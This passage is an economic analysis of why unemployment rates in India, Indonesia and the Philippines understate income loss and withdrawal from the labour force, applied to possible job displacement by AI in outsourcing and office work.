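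In these villages, the labour market adjusted through days of work. Wage work fell by more than 40 per cent from peak to lean months, yet the average daily wage was about 254 rupees in lean months and 252 in semi-peak ones. *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets* (Kaur, 2019) describes a survey in two Indian states that suggests one reason. Farm workers and employers thought it unfair to cut money wages and believed that workers would respond by working less hard. They were much less likely to object if inflation reduced what the same wage could buy.

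### Indonesia in 1998

Indonesia's economy grew by 7 to 8 per cent a year from the mid-1970s until the Asian financial crisis. Output then fell by about 12 per cent in 1998, according to *Wages, employment and economic shocks* (Thomas, Smith and colleagues, 2002). A fall that large would normally put millions of people out of work in a rich country.

Yet the national labour force survey counted 85.4 million people with work in 1997 and 87.7 million in 1998. The unemployment rate rose only from 4.7 to 5.5 per cent. With less output and more workers, output per worker fell by about 14 per cent.

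*Labor market transitions of men and women during an economic crisis* (Thomas, Beegle and Frankenberg, 2000) found that real hourly wages fell by about 40 per cent while employment changed little.

The researchers used thirteen years of annual labour force surveys to establish what was normal before the crisis. They also compared two rounds of the Indonesia Family Life Survey, which returns to the same households, to see what happened to particular people. The annual surveys cannot show this because they cover different people each time, and their averages can change simply because different people are working.

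Real wages can fall by 40 per cent even when employers raise pay. If prices rise by 80 per cent and pay rises by 8 per cent, a worker can buy 40 per cent less than before (1.08 / 1.80 = 0.60). Indonesia's currency had collapsed and prices were soaring, so employers could reduce real pay steeply without announcing a cut. Kaur's respondents in India found this kind of reduction easier to accept.

Falling pay also sent more people out to work. Frankenberg, Smith and Thomas (2003) used the same household survey in *Economic Shocks, Wealth, and Welfare* and found that families worked more even as real wages collapsed. Some households moved in together to share living costs. Families kept up their spending on food but cut back on semi-durable goods such as clothing, and rural households drew on their wealth. The crisis ruined some families and opened opportunities for others. Anyone judging the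 year by the number of people at work would have missed most of this, and could have mistaken the extra workers for a good sign.

The same events can be read more favourably. *Labour Market Adjustment to Indonesia's Economic Crisis* compares the country with two textbook extremes, one in which real wages stay fixed and jobs disappear, and one in which wages adjust freely. Indonesia was closer to the second. The paper argues that the way its labour market adjusted helps explain why the poor fared better than forecasters first expected. A family with three badly paid workers may be better off than one with a single well-paid worker and two who earn nothing.

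Indonesia's unemployment rate rose from 6.1 per cent in 2000 to 8.1 per cent in 2001, more than twice the rise recorded in the worst year of the Asian financial crisis. The 2001 survey also counted people who had lost hope of finding a job and people with a job to start in the future. Dhanani, Islam and Chowdhury conclude that the large increases in the official series came mainly from changes of definition in the mid-1990s and early 2000s. Much of the 2001 rise therefore probably came from the new definition.

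The same regional crisis looked different in the Philippines. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *Philippine Labor Force Survey* for October 1998 reported a labour force about a million larger than a year earlier, but only 374,000 more people in work. The unemployment rate was 9.6 per cent, and 23.7 per cent of workers were underemployed. Prices rose far more slowly in the Philippines than in Indonesia, so employers could less easily cut real wages without cutting money wages. That would fit Kaur's findings, but the two countries differed in many other ways. Low pay and open unemployment can rise together, and a poor country's headline unemployment rate sometimes responds to a crisis.

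### Why falling pay is hard to see

Indonesia's wage collapse was too large to miss. A smaller fall, limited to a few occupations, could easily escape the official figures.

Many labour force surveys collect earnings only from employees, so where most people work for themselves, the published average wage covers a minority of workers. If a bank clerk loses her job and opens a food stall that earns her less, she drops out of the earnings data, and the average wage doesn't reflect her lower earnings.

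Self-employed people's pay is hard to measure by asking them, because their income mixes pay for their work with profit on what they have invested. Suppose the former clerk takes in $150 a week, spends $90 on ingredients and fuel, and pays $10 for her pitch. She has $50 left after 50 hours of work, or $1 an hour. Her daughter also helps for 15 hours a week without pay, and counting those hours lowers the figure to 77 cents. The clerk bought her cart for $260 with her severance money. If it lasts two years, it costs her $2.50 a week, which lowers the figure to 73 cents. Asked what she makes in a week, she could honestly answer $150 or $50.

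Self-employed workers' hours are also uncertain. In Odisha, Breza and colleagues got noisier results when they measured self-employment in hours rather than days, which they attributed to the difficulty of remembering hours. Calculating hourly pay requires both income and hours, so errors in either affect the result.

Average wages can rise even when every remaining worker's pay falls. In an office with eight clerks on $200 a month and two managers on $600, the average is $280. If the owner buys an AI tool, dismisses four clerks and cuts everyone else's pay by 5 per cent, the average rises to about $317.

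| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks in the office | 8 at $200 | 4 at $190 |
| Managers in the office | 2 at $600 | 2 at $570 |
| Average pay in the office | $280 | $317 |
| Average earnings of the original ten people, if the dismissed clerks now earn $100 a month informally | $280 | $230 |

The average wage in the office rises by 13 per cent because the people who left were badly paid, but average earnings among the original ten people fall by 18 per cent. A survey that follows the same people can show this loss, as long as interviewers keep asking about earnings after someone becomes self-employed.

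### The attempt to count bad jobs

Labour statisticians have tried to account for people who work enough hours but in poor jobs. In 1998, the 16th International Conference of Labour Statisticians passed a resolution on underemployment that also covered "inadequate employment". This included people who wanted to change their work to use their skills more fully (skill-related) or to earn more (income-related).

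The ILO's *Development of an indicator of labour underutilisation*, a proposal written between the 1998 and 2013 conferences, explains why measuring unemployment was not enough. In poor countries, it argues, "the excess supply of labour gets absorbed through a decrease in earnings", and most people who can neither find nor create a job leave the labour force instead of being counted as unemployed. But the ILO saw little chance of changing the definition of unemployment, because nearly every country used it, many had long data series based on it, and rich countries in particular were unlikely to agree to a major change. The proposal adds that it would be unfair to criticise the unemployment rate for not doing something it was never meant to do.

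The ILO suggested a second indicator to publish alongside it. This would add several groups of employed people to the unemployed:

- people who are short of hours, as in time-related underemployment;
- people who work 40 hours a week or more and earn less than half of what the median employee earns in a month;
- people whose education exceeds what their job requires, whatever their hours.

It would also include some people outside the labour force, at least those who wanted a job and could start one but, for economic reasons, had stopped looking. Statisticians would publish each part separately for research.

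Whether the former clerk at her food stall counts depends on the test used. Suppose the median employee earns $300 a month for a 40-hour week, so the earnings line is $150. If the clerk works 60 hours a week and clears $160 a month, she is above the line, even though she earns only about 36 per cent of the median employee's hourly pay. Elsewhere the proposal defines low pay by the hour, and she would count under that definition. She would also count under the education test if she finished secondary school.

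A threshold set at half the median can also miss falls in pay, because it was designed to identify people whose pay is low. If everybody's real pay fell by 40 per cent, as average hourly wages did in Indonesia, the median would fall by 40 per cent too, and no more people would be below half of it. The indicator also wouldn't change if AI cut a copywriter's income from $900 to $500 a month, because she would still earn well above the median.

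The 2013 conference rewrote only two paragraphs of the 1998 resolution and did not make inadequate employment a headline measure. It recommended measures of skill-related and income-related inadequate employment only as extra information for a fuller assessment.

Measuring low pay faced practical as well as political obstacles. It requires reliable earnings data for the self-employed, which many surveys do not collect, and agreement on what counts as low pay. A definition based on what people want also risks including nearly everyone on a modest wage, as the early Philippine surveys had shown. Hours are much simpler to count, so the four standard rates cover hours but not pay.

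### What carries over to AI

The office workers whose jobs AI puts most at risk have little in common with day labourers in Odisha, but the lesson about survey questions applies to both. A dismissed clerk who runs a stall and would take another office job if offered one is in much the same position as a man who sells firewood because no farmer has hired him. Interviewers will miss her if they ask only people without work whether they wanted a job.

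Indonesia is a weaker guide to how fast pay might fall, because its crisis hit the whole economy within a year and inflation caused much of the drop in real wages. If an employer froze a clerk's salary while prices rose by 4 per cent a year, her real pay would take about 13 years to fall by 40 per cent. Unless inflation is high, employers who need fewer clerks are therefore more likely to hire less, cut hours or pay new hires less than to cut existing salaries sharply. Freelancers lack this protection, because clients can offer a lower price on the next order.

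A fall in pay caused by AI would also be concentrated in a small part of the workforce. The World Bank estimates that AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. If the workers in those jobs had been earning the average wage and lost 40 per cent of it, average pay across all workers would fall by 1.8 per cent. If they had been earning twice the average, it would fall by 3.6 per cent. Ordinary wage growth could hide either fall if it were spread over several years.

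In other ways, AI is less threatening than Indonesia's crisis was. When a whole economy shrinks by 12 per cent, people who lose income have few better jobs to move to. AI spreads occupation by occupation, and some employers may be expanding because of it, so displaced workers may have time to find comparable work. The Indonesian evidence cannot show how many would do so.

People whose own work AI cannot do may lose income as well. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) predicts that most effects on the country's informal workers will be indirect. If call centres and software firms cut jobs, their former staff will spend less with local traders and service providers. Cheaper supply chains among formal firms could change what small shops pay for stock and can charge for it. Lenders that use AI to judge applicants might also give credit to people banks used to turn away, which could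 raise some incomes. The paper does not estimate the size of these effects and lists informal employment as a research priority.

Software can also affect hours directly. Kumar and Narayanan's 2025 study of India's gig economy, cited in the same paper, found that algorithms already influence how platforms allocate work and judge performance. Many of the workers believed a person made those decisions. A delivery rider whose app sends him fewer orders still counts as employed, and he may not know why his earnings fell.

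## Leaving the labour force, or waiting for a better job

Many people who lose good jobs take worse ones, but some stop looking for work, and the unemployment rate then leaves them out.

### How withdrawal hides job loss

Suppose a town has a labour force of 100, of whom five are unemployed, so the unemployment rate is 5 per cent. AI takes over the jobs of two of the 95 employed people, and both give up looking for work. The labour force shrinks to 98 and the unemployment rate rises only to 5/98, or 5.1 per cent. If one of the five people who were already unemployed also gives up looking, the rate is 4/97, or 4.1 per cent, which is lower than before the town lost the two jobs.

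| | Before | Two displaced workers stop looking | One job seeker also gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Unemployed | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour force | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Participation rate | 62.5% | 61.3% | 60.6% |
| Share of working-age people with work | 59.4% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| LU3, if those who gave up would still take a job | 5.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

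The last row uses the rate that counts the potential labour force along with the unemployed, assuming that nobody was in the potential labour force at the start.

When displaced workers leave the labour force, the unemployment rate falls only if some people who were already searching for work also give up. At 5 per cent unemployment, one job seeker giving up for every 19 displaced workers who leave is enough to keep the rate unchanged.

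Something like this happened on a very small scale in Indian cities in 2026. The National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Monthly Bulletin May, 2026* (2026) included the headline "Urban UR falls to one-year low". The urban unemployment rate (UR) had fallen from 6.6 per cent in April to 6.4 per cent in May. The office's *Monthly Bulletin, PLFS July, 2026* (2026) shows that, over the same month, the share of urban adults with work fell from 46.8 to 46.6 per cent and labour force participation fell from 50.1 to 49.8 per cent.

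Changes that small are within the survey's margin of error, but a comparison over a full year gives a similar result. The Pioneer's *Unemployment rate dips to 5.1% in July* (2026) reports that urban unemployment fell from 7.2 per cent in July 2025 to 6.7 per cent in July 2026, while participation fell from 50.7 to 50.4 per cent. Those figures imply that about 47 per cent of urban adults had work in both months, so the share of people with work did not rise as unemployment fell.

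### The pandemic of 2020

The first year of the COVID-19 pandemic is the largest recent test of how much job loss leads people to leave the labour force. Global employment fell by 114 million between 2019 and 2020, according to the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook Trends 2021* (2021). Unemployment rose by only 33 million, while the labour force shrank by 81 million.

The split differed greatly between rich and poor countries. The last column is calculated from the ILO's figures.

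| Countries by income | Share of working-age people with work | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | LU3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2.2 points | +0.5 | −2.0 | About +0.8 |
| Lower-middle | −3.2 points | +1.2 | −2.7 | About +2.4 |
| Upper-middle | −2.5 points | +0.7 | −2.2 | About +2.3 |
| High | −2.0 points | +2.0 | −0.8 | About +2.4 |

High-income countries had the smallest fall in the share of people with work and by far the largest rise in unemployment. They lost 18 million jobs, and the number of unemployed people rose by 12 million. Upper-middle-income countries lost 48 million jobs, but the number of unemployed people rose by only 8 million. The headline unemployment rate rose almost three times as much in high-income countries as in upper-middle-income ones, but LU3, which also counts people who are available for work but not looking, or looking but not yet available, rose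 by nearly the same amount in both.

Some of this contrast comes from policy and from weak data. The United States accounted for 63 per cent of the additional unemployed people in high-income countries (ILO, January 2021), while European governments paid firms to keep idle workers on their books. The ILO had no labour force surveys for low-income countries and relied on modelling, so the first row of the table is the least certain.

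Women's employment was 5.0 per cent lower than the ILO would have expected without the pandemic, compared with 3.9 per cent for men. Almost nine in ten of the women who lost work left the labour force, compared with seven in ten of the men who did. Employment among people aged 15 to 24 fell by 8.7 per cent, yet the number of unemployed young people barely changed, because those without jobs stopped looking for work or put off starting to look.

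Pandemic data probably overstate how many people would leave the labour force if AI took their jobs. Lockdowns prevented many people from searching for work, and they also closed the markets and streets where people usually fall back on informal work. In 11 countries with data for the second quarter of 2020, informal employees were on average three times as likely as formal ones to lose their jobs. If a bank replaced its clerks with software, the markets would stay open and the clerks could still look for informal work there.

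Poor people did not stay away from work for long, either. Working hours in lower-middle-income countries were 29.0 per cent below their pre-crisis level in the second quarter of 2020, but only 9.3 per cent below it in the third. The ILO expected hours to keep recovering strongly in poorer countries because poverty forces people to take up any activity that earns money.

Between 2008 and 2009, by contrast, global unemployment rose by 22 million and the potential labour force by only 6 million, although that crisis hit rich countries hardest. According to the ILO's summary of research on past downturns, workers in high-income countries were more likely to leave the labour force and workers elsewhere were more likely to accept bad jobs, the opposite of the pattern in 2020. Most displaced workers in poor countries are therefore more likely to move into informal work than to leave the labour force,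 though withdrawal matters more for particular groups.

### Who gives up looking

Women with children or relatives to look after are the clearest case. In India, 44.4 per cent of women outside the labour force said the main reason was child care or other commitments at home, according to the National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026). Among men outside the labour force, 69.8 per cent were continuing their studies.

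Work among rural Indian women fell sharply in the spring of 2026. The figures below are per 1,000 women aged 15 and over.

| Rural women in India | March 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With work | 373 | 347 | 372 |
| In the labour force | 389 | 366 | 388 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 5.0% | 4.3% |

For every 1,000 women, 26 stopped working between March and June and the labour force shrank by 23, so the unemployment rate rose by less than one point. Employment had almost fully recovered by July. The fall in participation is too large to be sampling error. The most likely explanation is that farm work varies with the season, and AI played no part.

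India should be better than most countries at catching this kind of withdrawal. It counts someone without work as unemployed if she looked for work or was available for it, whereas the international standard requires both. A woman who has stopped searching but would take a job tomorrow is therefore unemployed in India but outside the labour force in most other countries. The women who left the Indian labour force that spring must mostly have told interviewers that they were neither looking for work nor available for it.

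People who live a day's travel from the nearest office employer also have little to gain from searching, and they may not be able to afford the bus fare. In 2025, unemployment among Indians aged 15 to 29 was 13.6 per cent in towns and 8.3 per cent in the countryside. Farming accounts for part of the gap, because it gives rural families work that counts as employment, but young people in villages also have fewer employers to approach.

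The third group is people who have never had a job. The ILO found that, outside high-income countries, most young people who lost work in 2020 or were about to enter the labour market dropped out or delayed their entry rather than becoming unemployed.

### Hiring that never happens

When a firm dismisses a clerk, its payroll shrinks, she may receive severance pay, and a survey interviewer can ask about her previous job. Suppose an outsourcing firm recruits fewer graduates instead of dismissing staff. One graduate it would have hired enrols in another course, a second helps in the family shop and a third keeps applying, and nothing in the survey connects any of them with the firm.

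Counting jobs that were never created requires an estimate of how many there would have been. The ILO made one for the pandemic by assuming that participation would have followed its long-term trend and that unemployment rates would have stayed at their 2019 level. By this estimate, the world had 144 million fewer jobs in 2020 than it would have had without the pandemic, a gap 30 million larger than the actual fall in employment since 2019. During the crisis of 2008 and 2009, global employment kept growing, but more slowly than expected.

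The jobs missing because of AI will be harder to estimate than those missing because of the pandemic. The pandemic had a clear last normal year and ended soon enough that the earlier trend was still a reasonable guide. AI spreads over many years, alongside changes in trade, interest rates and the number of people leaving university.

The loss can also continue after people enter the labour market. The ILO describes a study that followed several cohorts of young Brazilians and found that those who started out unemployed or in informal work were more likely to be in the same position in early adulthood, and earned less on average. The effects tended to be larger for people with few qualifications, so graduates may be less affected.

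### Young people outside work and education

Statisticians often track the share of young people who are not in employment, education or training (NEET). This rate counts people whether or not they are looking for work, so it does not fall when they stop searching. It rose from 19.7 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025, or 257 million people, according to Global Issues' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026), which reports on an ILO study published that August. Youth unemployment was 12.4 per cent, or 67 million people.

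The NEET group includes young people who are looking for a job, although Global Issues describes NEET status as complete disengagement from the labour market. Even if all 67 million unemployed young people were in the group, at least 190 million of its members would be outside the labour force. Vision IAS (2026), an Indian exam-preparation service that summarised the same study, reports that women make up more than two thirds of the NEET group. The NEET rate in low-income countries is 27.9 per cent, according to Lennon, citing the ILO's annual report. In India it was 25.0 per cent among people aged 15 to 29 in 2025.

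These figures are so far weak evidence about the effects of AI. Marriage, child care and a shortage of jobs kept NEET rates high long before chatbots existed, and a rise of 0.3 points in two years could have many causes. According to Vision IAS, the ILO considers 6.1 per cent of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 highly exposed to AI, so even a severe loss of those jobs would add only a few points to the global NEET rate.

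### Educated people who can afford to wait

The evidence so far mostly supports the view that headline unemployment misses a lot of job loss in poor countries, but much of that evidence concerns farm workers, people shut in by lockdowns, and women in villages. The jobs AI puts at risk belong mainly to educated people in towns, who in many poor countries are the group most likely to be openly unemployed. Their parents can feed them while they look for work, and a permanent office job pays so much more than selling snacks that a long search makes sense. If AI displaces mostly these people, they may be counted in the unemployment statistics.

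India is a good place to test this because it has a very large informal economy, a very large number of graduates, and an official survey that covers more than a million people.

| Unemployment in India | Annual measure, 2025 | Weekly measure, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 15 and over | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| People with secondary schooling or more | 6.5% | – |
| People aged 15 to 29 | 9.9% | 15.6% |
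| Urban people aged 15 to 29 | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| Urban women aged 15 to 29 | – | 27.2% |

The overall weekly rate has since fallen, to 4.9 per cent in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's unemployment rate eases to 4.9% in Oct; female participation rises* (2026). The monthly bulletins give results by age, sex and area but not by education.

Young graduates do far worse than the table suggests, except in its last row. Nearly 40 per cent of graduates aged 15 to 25 and 20 per cent of those aged 25 to 29 are unemployed, Chettri (2026) reports from Azim Premji University's *State of Working India 2026*. In 2023, 11 million of the 63 million graduates in their twenties were unemployed (Business Today, 2026). Graduates' share of all unemployed young people rose from 46 per cent in 2017 to 67 per cent in 2023, according to Rediff's *SCARY! India's Graduates Face Job Crunch* (2026).

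The objection is therefore right that many educated young people can and do wait for a better job. If people who lose office jobs could not stay jobless for long, few of them would still be without work half a year later. But only about half of unemployed Indian graduates find any kind of work within a year, according to Newsreel Asia's *From the Editor's Desk* (2026). Some of the rest may have stopped looking.

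However, only about 7 per cent of unemployed graduates get a permanent salaried job within the year, so most of those who find work take something temporary or informal. The lower unemployment rate among graduates in their late twenties fits this, although it compares different people at one time rather than following the same graduates as they age. Displaced graduates may therefore appear in unemployment statistics for only a year or two.

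High graduate unemployment also long predates AI. Newsreel Asia reports that it has stayed near 40 per cent for four decades, while the number of graduates has grown greatly. A high rate in 2027 would therefore not be evidence of AI displacement, and a rise might only mean that universities had expanded faster than office employment.

Young urban women complicate the test further. In July 2026, only 209 of every 1,000 were in the labour force. Of these, 152 had work and 57 were unemployed, which gives the 27.2 per cent unemployment rate in the table. The other 791 are not counted in the rate. Between March and July, the number with work fell from 159 to 152 and the number unemployed rose from about 51 to 57. Unlike in the villages, almost all of the fall in employment appeared as higher unemployment. But the sample of young urban women in the labour force is small, so the change could easily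 be due to chance.

### What India's measures leave out

India's published annual unemployment rate of 3.1 per cent is based on each person's usual situation over the past 365 days. A person counts as employed if she mainly worked during that period, or if she worked for at least 30 days alongside something else. A copywriter who loses her job at the end of August and searches full time until an interviewer visits in December counts as employed, because she worked for most of the year. So does a graduate who searched for eleven months and delivered parcels for one.

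The weekly measure covers only the past seven days, so both of them would count as unemployed if they had done no work that week. It is much better than the other measure for detecting recent job loss, and it is published every month.

India rebuilt the survey in January 2025, so it is hard to tell whether anything has changed since generative AI arrived. The number of households rose from about 102,000 to 272,000, interviewers now visit each household in four consecutive months, and the annual report covers the calendar year instead of July to June. The quarterly bulletins covered only towns until the end of 2024 (National Statistics Office, 2026). The office warns that the 2025 results may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. The apparent fall in youth unemployment from 10.3 per cent in 2024 to 9.9 per cent in 2025 therefore doesn't show that young people's prospects improved.

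### Young people in Chinese cities

China also has a large gap between overall and youth unemployment. Urban youth unemployment there reached 17.8 per cent in mid-2025, according to Lennon, while the overall rate for Asia and the Pacific was 4.1 per cent. China's youth figure has excluded students since the end of 2023, so it is a fairly direct measure of unemployment among young people who have finished their education. But it covers young city dwellers with every level of schooling, so it supports the objection only on age and location.

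Evidence that people stay unemployed while they wait for a better job is weaker in the poorest countries. In the surveys that Feng and colleagues collected, educated adults there were more likely than others to be unemployed, but the great majority were not, and fewer families could pay for years of waiting. The survey evidence mostly predates 2010 and leaves out job seekers under 25.

### When the rates would move

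India had 616 million workers and roughly 20 million unemployed people in 2025, an unemployment rate of 3.1 per cent. If AI removed a million jobs that graduates in their twenties would have held, and all of those million graduates looked for work, the headline rate would rise to about 3.3 per cent. The share of graduates in their twenties who are unemployed would rise from 17.5 to 19.0 per cent.

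A change of 0.2 points in the headline rate would be very hard to notice. The weekly rate fell from 5.4 to 5.1 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *India's Unemployment Rate Falls to 5.1% as Rural Joblessness Eases* (2026), which was an ordinary fluctuation. A rise of 1.5 points among young graduates would be easier to see. If half of the million then found some work within a year, as unemployed graduates do now, the graduate figure would fall back to about 18.3 per cent even if none of them got an office job.

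The headline rate would clearly show AI displacement only if the losses were large and sudden, the people affected kept looking for work, and the country had enough office jobs for their loss to affect the national rate. South Africa comes closer to meeting these conditions than India because its informal sector is small. The unemployment rate for young graduates would respond to much smaller losses, provided the statistics office measures it over a short period and publishes it often. It would still miss a 50-year-old bookkeeper who starts selling vegetables, or a mother who leaves a data-entry job and does not look for another.

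## What outsourcing in the Philippines and India shows so far

Companies in rich countries pay firms in Manila, Cebu and Bangalore to answer customers' calls, process invoices and write software. This industry is called business process outsourcing (BPO), or IT-BPM when it includes information technology. If AI is already displacing workers in countries where most work is informal, the first job losses should appear in this industry.

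Outsourced office work is formal and highly exposed to AI. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025), a study of South Asia, classes 60 per cent of the region's formal workers as exposed, against 17 per cent of its informal workers. These shares are not comparable with the ILO's because the study uses a different index and a lower cutoff. Call-centre agents rank high on exposure and low on complementarity, the study's term for how much a job still needs a person.

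Outsourcing buyers are often large foreign companies that can adopt new software quickly and order less when a contract ends. The call-centre operator TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and cost cutting, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The head of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 per cent.

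Low pay gives offshore workers some protection from being replaced by AI. Filipino call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, while the US average is about $2,866, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. If software that could replace one agent cost $800 a month, an employer would save about $2,000 a month by replacing an American on average pay but lose $300 by replacing a Filipino who earns $500. This protection shrinks as AI gets cheaper.

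### The Philippine industry's own figures

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned about $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. Its largest part, contact centres and business process management, added roughly 60,000 workers and reached 1.68 million.

In July 2026 IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing industry's association, cut its targets for 2028. Its 2022 roadmap had aimed for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue (Zapanta, *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*). IBPAP (2026) now projects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers. The lower figure is below the industry's 2025 employment, and the upper one is a best case. The association blamed the rapid adoption of AI and stronger competition from other countries (BusinessWorld,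 *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets*, 2026).

The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.90 million | $40.0 billion | $21,100 |
| 2028, original target | 2.50 million | $59.0 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new best case | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new worst case | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |

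Revenue per worker in 2028 is nearly the same in all three versions of IBPAP's forecast. IBPAP has lowered its job forecast along with its sales forecast, but it does not expect firms to need noticeably fewer workers per dollar of revenue than it expected in 2022. AI could still be behind the lower sales, if foreign clients use it to serve customers themselves or to bargain for lower prices.

The original target was also very ambitious. Punongbayan calculates that reaching 2.5 million by 2028 would have required growth of about 9.6 per cent a year. The new best case requires roughly 4 per cent, close to the 3.7 per cent he gives for 2025. He concludes that the cut partly corrects earlier optimism and does not by itself show a shock from AI. The worst case implies a decline of just under 1 per cent a year.

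Employment growth in Philippine outsourcing has so far slowed roughly in step with revenue growth. In 2023 revenue grew by 9.2 per cent and employment by 8.2 per cent, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026). In 2025 they grew by about 5 and 4.4 per cent. If AI had let firms do the same work with far fewer people, revenue would have grown much faster than employment. Revenue is forecast to grow by 5.3 per cent in 2026 and employment by 3.6 per cent, which would be the widest gap of the three years, though still a modest one.

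### Workers on "floating status"

Total employment in an industry can rise while many of its workers lose their jobs. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without formally ending their employment. Unions say firms often do this when a foreign client cancels a contract. Ammachchi reports that the outsourcing company Wipro put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status in late 2025, citing poor performance, and that the American company TTEC allegedly did the same to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Former TTEC employees said in a complaint to the labour department that the telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract. These reports do not show that AI took over the work.

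In labour force surveys, workers sent home generally count as employed for only about three months. An agent on floating status could therefore be counted as employed in June and unemployed in September, even if her situation had not changed. If she sold food at a market during that time, she would be counted as employed throughout.

### What happened to Philippine unemployment

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has used unemployment rates to argue that AI has not displaced offshore workers. He wrote in August 2026 that large-scale displacement should appear first in India and the Philippines, because outsourcing provides a large share of jobs there. By his figures, unemployment had fallen since 2021 from 9 to about 5 per cent in the Philippines and from around 7 to 6 per cent in India.

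Outsourcing employs just under 4 per cent of Filipino workers and about 1 per cent of Indian ones, far too few to support this argument. If Philippine outsourcing firms dismissed a tenth of their staff and all of them looked for work full time, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. *Jobless rate rises to 4-year high of 6% in July* (De Leon, 2026) reports that the rate rose by 1.1 points between June and July 2026 alone. The statistics office published the July figure ten days after Rogelberg's article on Slok's argument.

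The starting point matters too, because the pandemic was still depressing the Philippine economy in 2021. Monthly rates fluctuate, so comparing the same month in different years is safest.

| October | Unemployment rate | Underemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.4% | 16.1% |
| 2022 | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| 2023 | 4.2% | 11.7% |
| 2024 | 3.9% | – |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| 2026 | 5.7% | – |

The 2021 figures come from *Report on LFS October 2021* (2022) by NEDA, the government's planning agency, and the 2022 and 2023 figures from the Philippine Statistics Authority's *Employment Rate in October 2023 was Estimated at 95.8 Percent*. The 2024 and 2025 rates are from the Daily Tribune's *Underemployment rises to 5% in October 2025* (2025), though the headline should say "unemployment". The newest rate is from Yu's *Unemployment rises to 5.7% in October as agri, manufacturing shed jobs* (2026).

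Unemployment fell as the country recovered from the pandemic, and by October 2025 it was rising again. Neither the fall nor the rise is good evidence of whether AI is displacing workers. Outsourcing firms added about 80,000 jobs in 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *IT-BPM industry still bullish on growth*, and the job losses in Yu's headline were in farming and manufacturing.

A growing labour force explains much of the recent increase in Philippine unemployment. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the labour force grew by 1.63 million while employment grew by only 721,000, according to official figures in *菲律宾9月失业人数升至286万 就业市场承压* (Zhou, 2026). Unemployment rose by 909,000 to 2.86 million, and about two fifths of the additional unemployed were aged 15 to 24. Even in a good year, outsourcing adds only about one job for every twenty people added to the labour force over that period.

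Headline unemployment can rise after a large shock across several industries, even in an economy with a lot of informal work. The Philippine rate rose from 3.8 to 5.4 per cent in a year, while participation stayed at 64.5 per cent.

Informal work seems to have absorbed people at the same time. Yu reports that hotels, restaurants and other food services employed 678,000 more people in October 2026 than a year earlier, because there were many more food vendors at night markets. That is more than eight times as many jobs as outsourcing added in 2025. *Sharp rise in unemployment, surge in part-time and informal work* (2026), by the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research and advocacy group, found that part-time and informal work also grew alongside unemployment in July. Nobody has published figures on how many of the new vendors used to work in offices, or had hoped to.

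### How the Philippines counts the underemployed

Philippine underemployment rates look very high compared with international ones, partly because the Philippine definition is broader. The country's statistics authority counts employed people who are looking for an extra job or extra hours, according to ABS-CBN News' *Unemployment, underemployment rates climb in October* (2025). It counts them however many hours they already work, whereas the ILO's measure of time-related underemployment covers only people on short hours who are available for more.

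In October 2025, 5.81 million Filipinos, or 12 per cent of the employed, were underemployed by the national definition. About 56 per cent of them had worked less than 40 hours in the reference week. If all of those working short hours were available for more work, the ILO's measure with a 40-hour threshold would have counted about 3.3 million people, or 6.7 per cent of the employed. In October 2021 the government published both versions, with 16.1 per cent of workers underemployed and 10.7 per cent "visibly" underemployed, meaning that they also worked short hours.

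The broader definition can count workers displaced by AI whom the ILO's four rates miss. For example, a former call-centre agent who sells food for 50 hours a week and is looking for a second job because the stall earns too little counts as underemployed in the Philippines. As in the early Philippine surveys, though, anyone on low pay may want extra work, so the measure can show that low pay has become more widespread but not why.

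Underemployment was 11.0 per cent in September 2026, little changed from 11.1 per cent a year earlier, even though unemployment had risen sharply.

The Philippine definition of unemployment is also looser than the ILO's. Since April 2005 it has included people who are available for work but have a valid reason for not looking, according to PIDS's *Unemployment rate drops to 18-year low in October*. The Philippine rate should therefore include some discouraged workers whom the ILO's definition leaves out.

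### Job advertisements in South Asia

The best evidence from South Asia comes from job advertisements. The World Bank study used 28 million online listings that the research firm Lightcast collected between August 2020 and early 2025. Most were for office jobs in Indian cities. Professionals made up 51 per cent of the listings but only about 6 per cent of the region's workers, while farm workers made up 0.05 per cent of listings and 36 per cent of workers. This imbalance matters little for a study of outsourcing, although an advertisement shows only that an employer intended to hire, not that it did.

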